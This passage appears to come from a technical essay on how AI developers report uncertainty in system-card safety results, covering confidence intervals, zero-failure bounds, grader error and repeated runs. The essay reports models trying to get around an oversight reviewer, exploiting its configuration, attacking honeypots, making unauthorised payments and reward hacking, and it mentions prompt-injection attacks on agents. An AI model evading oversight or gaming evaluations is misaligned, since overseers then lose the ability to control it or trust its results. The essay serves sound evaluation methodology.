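The table of misaligned outcomes in office tasks also omits the number of trials. OpenAI placed Astra in simulated email, browsing and sales applications and recorded how often it caused harm, such as making an unauthorised payment. Overall, 3.4% of outcomes were misaligned. The rate was 3.0% when OpenAI also gave the model a confirmation policy, which lists the actions that need the user's approval, and OpenAI writes that the policy "reduced this rate further". For GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy cut the rate from 18.8% to 8.0%, which is hard to attribute to chance on a test of any reasonable size. Astra's drop of 0.4 points could more easily be due to chance,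 and its rate of data leaks was slightly higher with the policy, at 4.5% against 4.3%. Without the number of trials, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the policy made any difference to Astra on this test.

OpenAI's cybersecurity safety scores range from 0 (clearly disallowed) to 1 (safe). Each is a macro-average, which gives every source of test cases equal weight, whether it contributes 20 cases or 2,000. To estimate the uncertainty, a reader would need the number of cases and the spread of scores for each source, not just the total number of cases.

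### Zeros and their denominators

Several of the most reassuring results in OpenAI's card are zeros. In one test, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to get around a block after a second model, Auto-review, had just stopped one of its actions. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 5% of cases and Astra in none. The text doesn't give the number of cases, and a zero from 50 cases is much weaker evidence than a zero from 5,000.

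Readers can sometimes work out the minimum number of cases from another result in the same test. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a gap in Auto-review's configuration in 0.3% of cases. A nonzero rate that rounds to 0.3% requires at least 286 cases. If both models faced the same cases, Astra's result of zero is also based on at least 286.

OpenAI's later appendix on dots, its always-on agents powered by Astra, is better in this respect. In one test, OpenAI sent each of 100 simulated agents 500 emails, 166 of which contained attacks, and none of the attacks succeeded. The card gives all these numbers, but the reader still has to choose the right denominator. The cautious choice is the 100 agents rather than the 16,600 attack emails, because emails that reach the same agent in the same session are not independent tests. An agent that becomes suspicious after the first few attacks may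 dismiss the rest.

The same appendix reports a misalignment rate of "0.00%" across 151 tasks. One failure would have made it 0.66%, so the two decimal places suggest more precision than the test has. A score of 78.05% on a test of debugging research experiments has the same problem. It corresponds to 32 of 41 bugs, and one more would have raised it by 2.4 points.

### Runs and attempts

OpenAI states the number of attempts when the scoring depends on it. On ExploitBench, a model has five attempts at each of 41 known flaws and receives credit for anything achieved in any of them. Astra's score of 100% therefore means that at least one of the five attempts worked on each flaw. For one of its own tests, Irregular reported both that Astra solved nine of ten challenges at least once and that its average success rate was 59%. The first figure alone would give a very different impression of the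 model's reliability.

When the score is a plain average, the text tends to omit the number of runs. On the virology test, for example, OpenAI reports a score of 55.78% for Astra but not the number of runs. The test has 322 questions, and a model gets credit for a question only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. A single run could therefore produce 55.59% (179 correct) or 55.90% (180 correct), but nothing in between. A score of 55.78% requires at least five runs, with 898 correct out of 1,610. Five runs also fit the second score that OpenAI reports for this test, 63.11%. By the same reasoning, the score of 41.36% on laboratory protocols requires at least three runs of the 108 questions.

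OpenAI repeated these tests and presumably has the total from each run. Reporting the lowest and highest totals would take a few words and show how much the model's answers vary.

The alignment tests happen to show this kind of variation. In late September OpenAI ran slightly updated versions of several of them and published new figures for the older models too. The rate at which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around Auto-review rose from 5% to 7.3%. Its rate of attacking a honeypot, a tempting target that OpenAI had planted outside the assigned task, rose from 55.4% to 59.6%. Some of the change may come from the updates and some from chance, and readers can't separate the two from the card. Neither change affects the comparison with Astra, which made no attempts in either test. But the Auto-review rate rose by almost half of its original value, so the 5% figure can't be treated as an exact property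 of the older model.

Not every result needs repeated runs. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached its "Critical" level of cyber capability, partly because the model broke into a widely used browser and the core of an operating system without expert help. The card describes these set-ups in unusual detail, including the reasoning effort, web access, up to 64 helper agents, and 29 hours for the first working browser attack, but it gives no success rate. One verified success was enough to show that the model could do this at all, though a single failure would have been far less informative.

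### Sampling settings and corrections

OpenAI states that it ran most of its alignment tests at maximum reasoning effort. It describes the setup of the biological tests only in general terms, saying that it tried a variety of ways to elicit the model's abilities and that the scores are a lower bound. For one of these tests, in which the model predicts how well altered virus shells package genetic material, OpenAI also lists the computing environment, the programming tools, and access to web search. None of the descriptions of the nine results in the table include the sampling temperature.

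Two recent corrections show why test settings are worth publishing. OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench scores on September 22, almost three weeks after release, because it had misconfigured the original test. Anthropic corrected its card for Fable 5 two days after publishing it in June. Anthropic had written that the model did best on the Vending-Bench test at "max effort", but the best result came at "high effort". Anyone who tried to reproduce the original claim would have used the wrong setting. If a developer doesn't publish a setting, outsiders have little chance of noticing that it was wrong.

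OpenAI also warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions than those it first released, and that changes to graders and test questions make scores from different cards hard to compare. On ExploitBench, for instance, a new scoring rule and new software raised scores slightly. On SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in browsers, OpenAI replaced the public grading program because it sometimes misjudged the cause of a crash. These changes may well have improved the tests, but they also mean that a reviewer comparing an older model with a newer one should take both scores from the newer model's card.

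According to Anthropic's system card, figures for other developers' models generally come from those developers' own publications or from public leaderboards, though Anthropic ran some of the tests itself. Two bars in the same chart may therefore reflect different test settings.

### Refusals can move a score more than sampling error

Models with safety training refuse some questions in dangerous-capability tests, so their scores depend on how the developer counts refusals. On the virology test, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 55.78% with refusals counted as wrong and 63.11% with refusals counted as correct. The second figure is an upper bound on what the model knows. SecureBio, which created the test, excludes refused questions, which would give about 60.2% on OpenAI's numbers. SecureBio's own run, on a pre-release version of the model, produced 57.8%.

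The treatment of refusals can shift the score by up to 7.3 points. That is more than the margin of about 5.4 points either side that the simple formula gives for a test of 322 questions, and no confidence interval would include this shift.

On the tacit-knowledge test, whether Astra exceeds OpenAI's 80% threshold for concern depends on how OpenAI counts refusals. Astra scored 63.33% (38 of 60 questions) with refusals counted as wrong and 90.00% (54 of 60) with refusals counted as correct. OpenAI cautiously used the higher score and treated the model as above the threshold. It published both scores, so a reviewer can see that 16 refused questions account for the entire difference.

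For some tests of more advanced biological skills, OpenAI ran both the ordinary model and a helpful-only version and put the more worrying result in its summary table. For example, the two scores on a test of predicting how viruses enter cells were 0.42 and 0.45, and the table lists 0.45. Using the higher score is sensible for a safety threshold, but the higher of two noisy scores tends to overstate the model's average score, so these entries aren't ordinary estimates.

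### Where developers put the statistics

In the cards from OpenAI and Anthropic, the statistics for a result, where they exist, are usually beside it or in a caption. Anthropic gives some results with a plus-or-minus figure, which matched the half-width of a 95% interval in the only case simple enough to check, a set of 300 prompts about elections. Some of the card's wording is less precise. For example, Anthropic states in the summary that Mythos 5.1's net score on factual questions is slightly below that of Mythos 5, "within error bars", but doesn't define the bars there. The gap between the two scores could be about twice as large if the bars are 95% intervals as it could be if they are standard errors.

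Anthropic often reports detailed counts. Its accounts of the attack on the coding agent and of the browser-exploit test both allow a reader to separate items from attempts. OpenAI's account of the comparable Gray Swan test is harder to use because it omits the number of "behaviors", the harmful actions that the attacks aim for. It gives 1,810 attacks and a success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts, averaged across behaviors. Anthropic's card describes a Gray Swan benchmark built from 1,804 attacks, so the two companies may not have used exactly the same set.

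Other developers keep the statistics further from the headline results. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* describes its cards as "simple, structured overviews", and the company's safety page directs readers to separate safety reports for full evaluation results. If a Gemini model card gives no interval, the matching safety report may still include one. Meta's report on Muse Spark 1.1 has an appendix called "Sample Size and Confidence Interval Estimates" on page 111, next to another on how Meta configured the tests. Having this information in one place makes it easy to find for readers who know to check the appendices.

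### One test, a year and a half apart

Reporting on the virology test can be compared directly with 2025, because Reed and colleagues examined how OpenAI reported it for o3. OpenAI used the easier single-select format for that model and gave no labelled confidence interval.

For Astra, OpenAI used the harder format that SecureBio recommends. It reports the number of questions and the basis for its threshold. Thirty-six virology experts averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI set the threshold at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. It also reports Astra's score with and without the adjustment for refusals. Readers can therefore tell how hard the test is and how the model compares with specialists, and can calculate a rough interval from the score and the number of questions.

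Two of the gaps that Reed and colleagues identified remain. The text gives no interval for the virology score, although OpenAI evidently ran the test several times and publishes intervals for other results in the same card. The description of elicitation for this test is also still too general for a reader to judge whether a different set-up would have produced a higher score. Most of the improvement is in the choice of format and the explanation of the threshold, and one test from one developer is not enough to show that statistical reporting has improved across the industry since 2025.

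## Putting an interval around one reported score

OpenAI reported the number of items for nearly all of its capability tests of GPT-6 Astra but gave no intervals around the scores. If a score is the share of items that the model got right, a reader can calculate the interval with a few minutes of arithmetic. Most of the effort goes into finding the right number of items and deciding how far the result applies beyond the test.

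### Finding the number of items

The number of items may be in the card's text, a caption or an appendix. If the developer used a public benchmark unchanged, the number may also be in the benchmark's original paper. Repeated attempts at the same item don't increase the number.

If a card gives only a score, a reader can use the smallest number of responses consistent with its digits, which is 400 for Astra's 0.998 on severe biology requests. The interval will then, if anything, be too wide, provided that the responses came from different prompts. A reader can't compute an interval without some number of responses, because a score of 95% could mean 19 out of 20, with an interval of about 76% to 99%, or 1,900 out of 2,000, with an interval of about 94% to 96%.

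Outside testers sometimes publish a standard error when the developer doesn't. Epoch AI, a research group that runs public benchmarks itself, publishes standard errors with its results. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it measured GPT-5 at 84.5% with a standard error of 2.2 points, while OpenAI had reported 85.7%. A reader could reasonably assume a similar standard error for OpenAI's figure. Safety tests rarely have such outside estimates, since outsiders can't run most of them.

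### Why the simple formula fails, and what to use instead

The simple interval, $p \pm 1.96 \times SE$, relies on the bell-curve approximation justified by the central limit theorem (CLT). Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against this formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. They simulated thousands of small tests with known true scores. With 100 items, the nominal 95% interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time.

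That average covers true scores from 0% to 100%, but the formula does much worse near the ends, where safety results tend to be. If a model's true failure rate is 1%, a test of 100 prompts will show no failures 37% of the time. The simple formula then gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%, which excludes the true rate. When the score is close to 0% or 100% but not exactly either, the interval includes impossible values. With 100 items, this happens for scores below about 4% or above about 96%.

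Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which OpenAI used for its test of deliberate underperformance. A Wilson interval contains every true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, where the standard error comes from the candidate true rate instead of the observed one. Solving for the two ends gives

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

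where $\hat p$ is the observed score, $n$ is the number of items and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The formula pulls the middle of the interval slightly towards 50%, and the interval never leaves the range from 0% to 100%. SciPy, a free library for the Python programming language, has a function that computes it.

| Result | Simple interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 17 of 33 | 34.5% to 68.6% | 35.2% to 67.5% |
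| 299 of 300 | 99.0% to 100.3% | 98.1% to 99.9% |
| 41 of 41 | 100% to 100% | 91.4% to 100% |
| 0 of 300 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.3% |

The two methods nearly agree in the first row and differ most when scores are close to 100%, which is where safety claims are strongest. The second row matches Anthropic's result for Mythos 5.1 on harmful prompts about elections. The failure rate there could be as high as 1.0% under the simple formula and 1.9% under Wilson's. The third row matches Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, where the model had five attempts at each of 41 flaws. Under Wilson's formula, that score is compatible with a success rate as low as 91% on similar flaws with the same five-attempt rule.

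Bootstrapping, another common method, draws many new samples from the test's own results and measures how much their averages vary. Bowyer and colleagues found that in small tests its intervals were too narrow, like those from the simple formula. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against bootstrapping for tests with fewer than 100 items.

Some tests give partial credit, so an item can score 0.4 or 0.7. The Wilson formula is not designed for such scores. But Miller notes that the simple standard error, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, is if anything too large when scores fall between 0 and 1, so an outsider who knows only the average score and the number of items can use it as a cautious estimate.

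### A biological test with 33 questions

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 includes the private test of bioweapons knowledge that Reed and colleagues examined. Staff at the consultancy Deloitte wrote the test's 33 questions, and outside experts graded the answers by hand. Both models outperformed human experts on 17 questions, below Anthropic's threshold for concern of 27.

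A score of 17 out of 33 is 51.5%, with a margin of about 17 percentage points either way. The Wilson interval runs from about 12 to 22 questions out of 33. The threshold of 27 is well above it, so sampling error alone does not undermine Anthropic's conclusion that the models were below the threshold. If the models had scored 23, the interval would have included the threshold.

The same interval shows that a small change in score means little on this test, where one question is worth three percentage points. Two earlier Claude models had scored 18, and Anthropic described the new result as slightly lower.

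The interval describes how the models might do on other questions that Deloitte's staff could have written in the same way. It does not account for disagreement among the graders. Anthropic evidently considered that disagreement important, since it said the test had "low scoring reliability due to human grading". Anthropic could have measured the disagreement by having a second group of experts grade the same answers.

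### Items that come in groups

Both formulas treat the items as independent, but in many tests they aren't. Several questions may be about the same passage, or one prompt may appear in ten languages. If a model misunderstands the passage, it will probably get all the questions about it wrong, so ten such questions provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences:

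$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c} D_c^2}, \qquad D_c = \sum_{i \text{ in } c}(s_i-\bar s)$$

Here $s_i$ is the score on item $i$, $\bar s$ is the overall average, and $D_c$ is the sum of $s_i - \bar s$ over the items in group $c$. When the items in a group tend to be right or wrong together, these differences tend to have the same sign, which increases the standard error. If the items are unrelated, the differences partly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

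Miller applied both formulas to results from Anthropic's models on three public benchmarks. The last column below converts the difference into the number of independent questions that would give the same precision.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered error divided by ordinary error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
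| MGSM (mathematics in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

The size of the correction depends on the number of questions per group and on how strongly the answers within a group agree. That agreement is hard to guess from a description of the test.

Miller's formula needs the score on every item, which cards don't normally print. An outsider can use a shortcut from survey statistics called the design effect. If each group has $m$ items, and $\rho$ is the correlation between scores in the same group (0 for unrelated items, 1 for items that always agree), the variance grows by a factor of

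$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Dividing the number of items by this factor gives an effective number, which can go into the Wilson formula in place of $n$.

The difficulty is finding a value for $\rho$. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested whether a value estimated from other results would be good enough. One of the benchmarks, GSM-Symbolic, consists of school mathematics problems made by changing the details in templates. A small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws of 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when the 100 problems came from only 10 templates. The ordinary 95% interval stayed the same width, so the share of intervals containing the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

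Qiu then estimated $\rho$ on one set of problems and used it to widen the intervals on others. In the grouped designs, the widened intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time. Resampling whole groups from the test itself worked less well. With 10 templates, the resulting intervals contained the true score 85% of the time, because 10 groups are too few to estimate well how groups differ. Bowyer and colleagues likewise found that clustered standard errors were too small in small tests. Even for a developer who has all the data, using $\rho$ from a similar benchmark may therefore be better than estimating it from a test with only a few groups.

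$\rho$ varies widely in Qiu's study. It was about 0.74 for variants of a template and about 0.04 for a typical system on tasks from the same software project in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark.

These two values of $\rho$ can put rough bounds on the margin of error for the SRE-Bench result in OpenAI's card for Astra, where 262 program files came from 19 programs. At an illustrative score of 50%, the margin would be about 6 points either way if the files were independent. With about 14 files per program, it would be about 7 points if $\rho$ were 0.04 and about 20 if it were 0.74. The higher value seems more plausible because the files are differently compiled versions of the same programs.

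Some printed intervals show signs of such a correction. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 responded harmlessly to 98.43% (± 0.30%) of harmful requests, on tens of thousands of prompts. The simple formula gives ± 0.17% for 20,000 independent prompts. If the printed ± 0.30% is the half-width of a 95% interval, it corresponds to about 6,600 independent prompts. Anthropic ran these tests in several languages, with and without extended thinking, so it may have allowed for related prompts, though the card's description of the test doesn't mention this.

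Grouped problems call for a wider interval only when the groups themselves could vary from sample to sample. Qiu also grouped the problems in MATH-500, another mathematics benchmark, by subject and difficulty. The score varied almost three times as much when each draw contained a different selection of groups as when the mix stayed fixed. With a fixed mix, the ordinary intervals were wide enough. So in Anthropic's test of ten named pathogens, differences between pathogens count as sampling error only if someone extends the claim to pathogens outside the test.

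### Zero observed failures

Suppose that a model produces no failures on $n$ independent items. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A result of 0 out of 300 is therefore compatible with a failure rate of 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million similar requests. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to establish that. The Wilson limit is slightly higher, at 1.3%, because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% for each end. The one-sided limit rises to about $4.7/n$ with one observed failure and about $6.3/n$ with two.

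The zeros in OpenAI's card for Astra look quite different from one another when a reader applies this rule:

| Result with no failures | Number used | Upper limit | Failures in a million similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts to get around Auto-review | at least 286 cases | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| Attacks by email on simulated agents | 100 agents | 3.0% | 30,000 |
| Misaligned outcomes of the dots agents | 151 tasks | 2.0% | 20,000 |
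| Misbehaviour at the highest severity in simulated staff use | 54,218 tasks | 0.006% | 55 |

The figure of 286 is valid only if Astra faced the same cases as its predecessor. For the email attacks, using the 16,600 emails as the denominator instead of the 100 agents would lower the limit from 3% to 0.02%, so this choice matters more than anything else in the calculation. All four limits are also valid only if the grader would have caught a failure.

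A developer would need about three million requests without a failure to support a claim that a model fails less than once in a million requests. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a one-in-a-million failure rate would still produce one harmful output a day on average at a million queries a day.

### Are the test and real use alike?

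Going from 0 failures out of 300 to at most 10,000 in a million assumes that the million prompts are similar to the test prompts. Developers often choose test prompts for their difficulty, and the failure rate in ordinary use may then be far below the limit. The rate may also be above the limit if attackers find methods that the test didn't include.

OpenAI has measured how well one kind of test predicts a model's behavior in real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations from an earlier model's users, removed identifying information, and had the new model write the next reply. After release, they applied the same automated graders to real conversations with the new model and compared the rates. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series releases.

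Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was on a form of cheating called calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues predicted it in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies and found it in 35.2. They attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as how the model's tools behaved. An ordinary confidence interval around 1.7 would not have accounted for such differences. Overall, simulation did about as well as assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although it did better for behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

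The tests in OpenAI's system cards that use deliberately challenging prompts were less informative about real use than simulated deployment. For behaviours whose real rate changed by at least half, these tests predicted the direction of the change correctly in 54% of comparable cases, which is close to chance, while simulated deployment did so in 92%. A failure rate on challenging prompts can still show how a model behaves under pressure, but multiplying it by the number of users would not give a sensible forecast of failures in real use.

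### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

The limit of $3/n$ uses only the fact that the test found no failures. A developer can learn more from the same prompts by sampling many answers to each one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the share of its answers that show a given behaviour. A prompt that produces instructions for a poison in 1 of 1,000 answers would usually look safe if the developer sampled only one answer.

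The highest elicitation probability in a set of prompts tends to rise as the set grows. Jones and colleagues found that $-\ln Q(n)$ often falls by roughly the same proportion each time $n$ grows tenfold, where $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Their method fits this pattern to the ten highest values in a test and extrapolates to larger $n$.

For example, suppose that the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 0.1%, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1%. Then $-\ln Q$ has dropped by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it drops by another third, to about 3.1, the worst prompt in 10,000 has a probability of 4.6%. One more step gives about 13% for the worst in 100,000. That prompt would work about once in eight tries, even though no prompt in the original test worked more than once in a hundred.

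Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is imprecise, but it may be enough to separate a negligible risk from a serious one. The forecasts are based on only ten values, so an unusual test set can make them inaccurate. The method also assumes that the test and deployment prompts come from the same source, so it accounts for the difference in scale but not for deployment prompts that are unlike the test prompts. The experiments went up to about a thousand times the size of the test, and deployments can be far larger.

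Later work tries to measure the small probabilities with less computation. Angell and colleagues first showed that checking a single answer per request can miss harmful behavior. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of them.

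Taking 10,000 samples for every prompt takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common. They then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. This technique, called importance sampling, can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. It requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for closed models.

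*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need such access and applies it to two frontier models, but the only behaviour studied is excessive use of computing resources. It also notes that OpenAI's simulated deployments lose resolution as events become rarer, which the $3/n$ rule would predict.

None of these methods works on a published failure rate. The method of Jones and colleagues would require a developer to report the number of prompts and the ten highest elicitation probabilities. These figures would fit in a footnote, and a regulator could ask for them.

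### Correcting for an automated grader

A card's failure rate is usually the rate at which a grader, often another AI model, flagged responses as failures. Graders miss some failures and flag some acceptable responses. The sensitivity of a grader is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable responses that it correctly passes. If the true failure rate is $\theta$, the flagged rate will be

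$$p = \text{sensitivity} \times \theta + (1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-\theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests:

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

If a grader with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 2% of responses as failures, the corrected failure rate is $0.01/0.79$, or about 1.3%. In 10,000 responses, that is about 127 real failures, of which the grader catches about 101 and misses about 25. It also flags about 99 of the 9,873 acceptable responses, so about half of the 200 reported failures are false alarms.

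When failures are rare, the result depends mostly on the specificity. In this example, if the specificity were 98%, there might be no real failures, and if it were 100%, the true failure rate would be 2.5%. Few developers could distinguish between these two specificities without having people check hundreds of acceptable responses.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that takes this into account. Its variance is approximately

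$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

where $q_1$ is the sensitivity, $q_0$ is the specificity, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of real failures and acceptable responses that people checked to estimate them. Suppose that the 2% came from 10,000 responses, and that people had checked 200 acceptable responses and 50 failures. The raw score would have a margin of less than 0.3 points either way. The corrected score would have an interval from 0% to about 3%, and around 95% of its variance would come from the uncertain specificity. Grading another 10,000 responses automatically would barely change this. Having people check more of the acceptable responses would.

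When a grader finds no failures, its sensitivity matters more. If it catches 80% of failures, the upper limit of $3/n$ rises to $3/(0.8n)$, so 0 out of 300 is compatible with a failure rate as high as about 1.25%.

The correction can make a score less accurate if the error rates are wrong. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that a mistake in them affects the corrected score more as the denominator shrinks, and that a grader's accuracy can depend on which model's answers it grades. For one grader, the denominator was 0.53 on biology answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3 to questions from the same benchmark. In some of Fiedler's simulations, a correction based on another model's answers was worse than none. So a developer needs to check the grader against people's judgments of the new model's own responses, rather than reuse error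 rates measured on an earlier model.

The correction requires separate rates for missed failures and false alarms, which a statement that the grader agrees well with humans doesn't provide. Arawjo also shows that a grader with high agreement can still produce false findings when researchers run statistical tests on its raw scores. If a card gives no error rates, a reader can try a few plausible values and see whether the conclusion changes.

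### Is sampling error worth calculating?

A sceptic might say that an interval addresses a smaller problem than mistakes about what counts as a success. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model can complete with a given reliability. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the task or its scoring instead of doing the work. After METR stopped counting these as successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

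A confidence interval around 13 hours would have shown how precisely METR had measured a mixture of skill and cheating. METR (2026) reported a similar problem with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its measurement for that model "depends heavily" on how it detects and treats cheating, and it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

The sceptic is right that an interval doesn't cover such errors, so it gives only a minimum for the total uncertainty. But these errors are not always larger than sampling error. Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores for eight leading models with its own runs. The two scores for each model differed by at most 2.8 points, and every difference was within one standard error of Epoch AI's result. GPQA's multiple-choice questions leave less room for reward hacking than a long programming task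 does, so sampling error probably accounts for a larger share of the uncertainty in tests of this kind.

Sampling error is also the part of the uncertainty that an outsider can calculate without the developer's help. Finding reward hacking requires reading the model's transcripts, which outsiders rarely receive. If the interval from sampling error alone includes both acceptable and unacceptable failure rates, a reviewer knows that the result can't show whether the failure rate is acceptable, and can ask for a larger test before asking for the transcripts.

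## What repeated runs and sampling settings change

The intervals so far count each item once, however many times the model tried it. Extra attempts add information, but how much depends on why the model's results vary.

### Two sources of variation

Suppose that each item has its own success rate, the share of attempts on which the model would succeed if it tried that item indefinitely. Between-item variance, $\sigma_b^2$, is the variance of these rates across items. Within-item variance, $\sigma_w^2$, arises because the model answers the same item differently on different attempts. For an item with success rate $p_i$ it is $p_i(1-p_i)$, and the figure for a test is the average over its items. If a model completes $K$ runs of $n$ items, the variance of its mean score is

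$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/K}{n}$$

and the standard error is the square root. More runs shrink only the second term, while more items shrink both. Miller applied this decomposition to language models, and Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the two parts data noise and prediction noise.

Suppose a model has a mean score of 50% on each of two 100-item tests. On the first, it has a 50% chance of passing each item. The between-item variance is zero and the within-item variance is 0.25, so the standard error is 5 points after one run and 1.6 points after ten. On the second, the model passes the same 50 items on every run and fails the other 50. All of the variance is between items, so the standard error is 5 points regardless of the number of runs.

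A single run isn't enough to tell these two tests apart. For right-or-wrong items, the two variances always add up to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the mean score. With $K=1$ the formula uses only their sum, so the simple standard error works for a single run even when the split between them is unknown.

Those standard errors are for generalising to other items of the same kind. Someone who cares only about these 100 items can drop the between-item term, which leaves a variance of $\sigma_w^2/(nK)$. After one run, the coin-toss test still has a standard error of 5 points, while the other test has a standard error of zero because every run would give exactly 50%.

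### How much extra runs help in practice

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) estimated both variances for 16 models on 99 recent programming problems. Each model tried each problem five times under each of two prompts, usually at a temperature of 0.3. On average, about 80% of the problems had the same result on all five attempts, so repetition had little variation to average out. Even unlimited runs would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one.

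The 495 attempts under one prompt consist of five attempts at each of 99 problems, and the correlation between attempts at the same problem was typically about 0.74. This gives a design effect of about 4, so the 495 attempts are equivalent to about 125 independent ones. An analyst who treated them as 495 independent items would get an interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems, but about twice as wide as it should be for these 99 problems.

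Readers can use the formula to put bounds on the margin of error for a published score. OpenAI's score of 55.78% for GPT-6 Astra on the virology test appears to come from five runs of 322 questions. If all the variance is between items, the 95% margin is 5.4 points either way, the same as for one run. If all the variance is within items, the margin is 2.4 points. With the typical split that Zhou and colleagues found, the margin would be about 4.8 points. A reviewer who doesn't know the split should use the widest margin.

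Agents' scores can vary more from run to run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three open-weight models, each with two kinds of agent software and at two temperatures, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. It ran each configuration ten times. A configuration's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

If a developer publishes this kind of spread, readers can estimate the split. The variance of the run scores is approximately $\sigma_w^2/n$, so multiplying it by the number of items gives the within-item variance. In one configuration, DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. That gives $500 \times 0.015^2 = 0.11$, about half of the total variance of 0.23. For Devstral-2, which averaged 63.5% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points in one configuration, the share is about a quarter. These estimates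 are rough because each variance is calculated from only ten scores. Wang shows that item-level results from the same runs give a much more precise estimate.

Scores on a single task can vary far more between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one attempt at a task and 0.10 on another. The testers had reset the software to the same starting state before each attempt.

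Whether a developer should spend money on more runs or more items depends on what an item costs. On the benchmark that Zhou and colleagues used, repeating runs becomes worthwhile once a new verified problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as one attempt. Questions that experts write by hand, such as those in many biological tests, almost certainly cost more than that. Two or three runs are also worth having because they allow a rough estimate of the split.

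### What a 1% failure rate can hide

If a model complies with 1% of harmful requests on average, each request may work one time in a hundred, or 1% of requests may always work and the rest never. In the first case, someone who sends the same request 100 times will succeed at least once with a probability of $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, if the attempts are independent. In the second, repeating a request doesn't help, but anyone who finds one that works can use it every time. Limiting retries would help in the first case, while in the second the developer could look for the requests that work and fix the model's responses to them.

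A 1% failure rate could mean that every request fails one time in a hundred, or that one request in a hundred always fails and the rest never do. One run of 1,000 requests would produce about ten failures in either case, but a second run of the same requests would usually distinguish the two. In the first case, each request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing both times, so there would probably be no repeat failures. In the second, the same requests would fail again.

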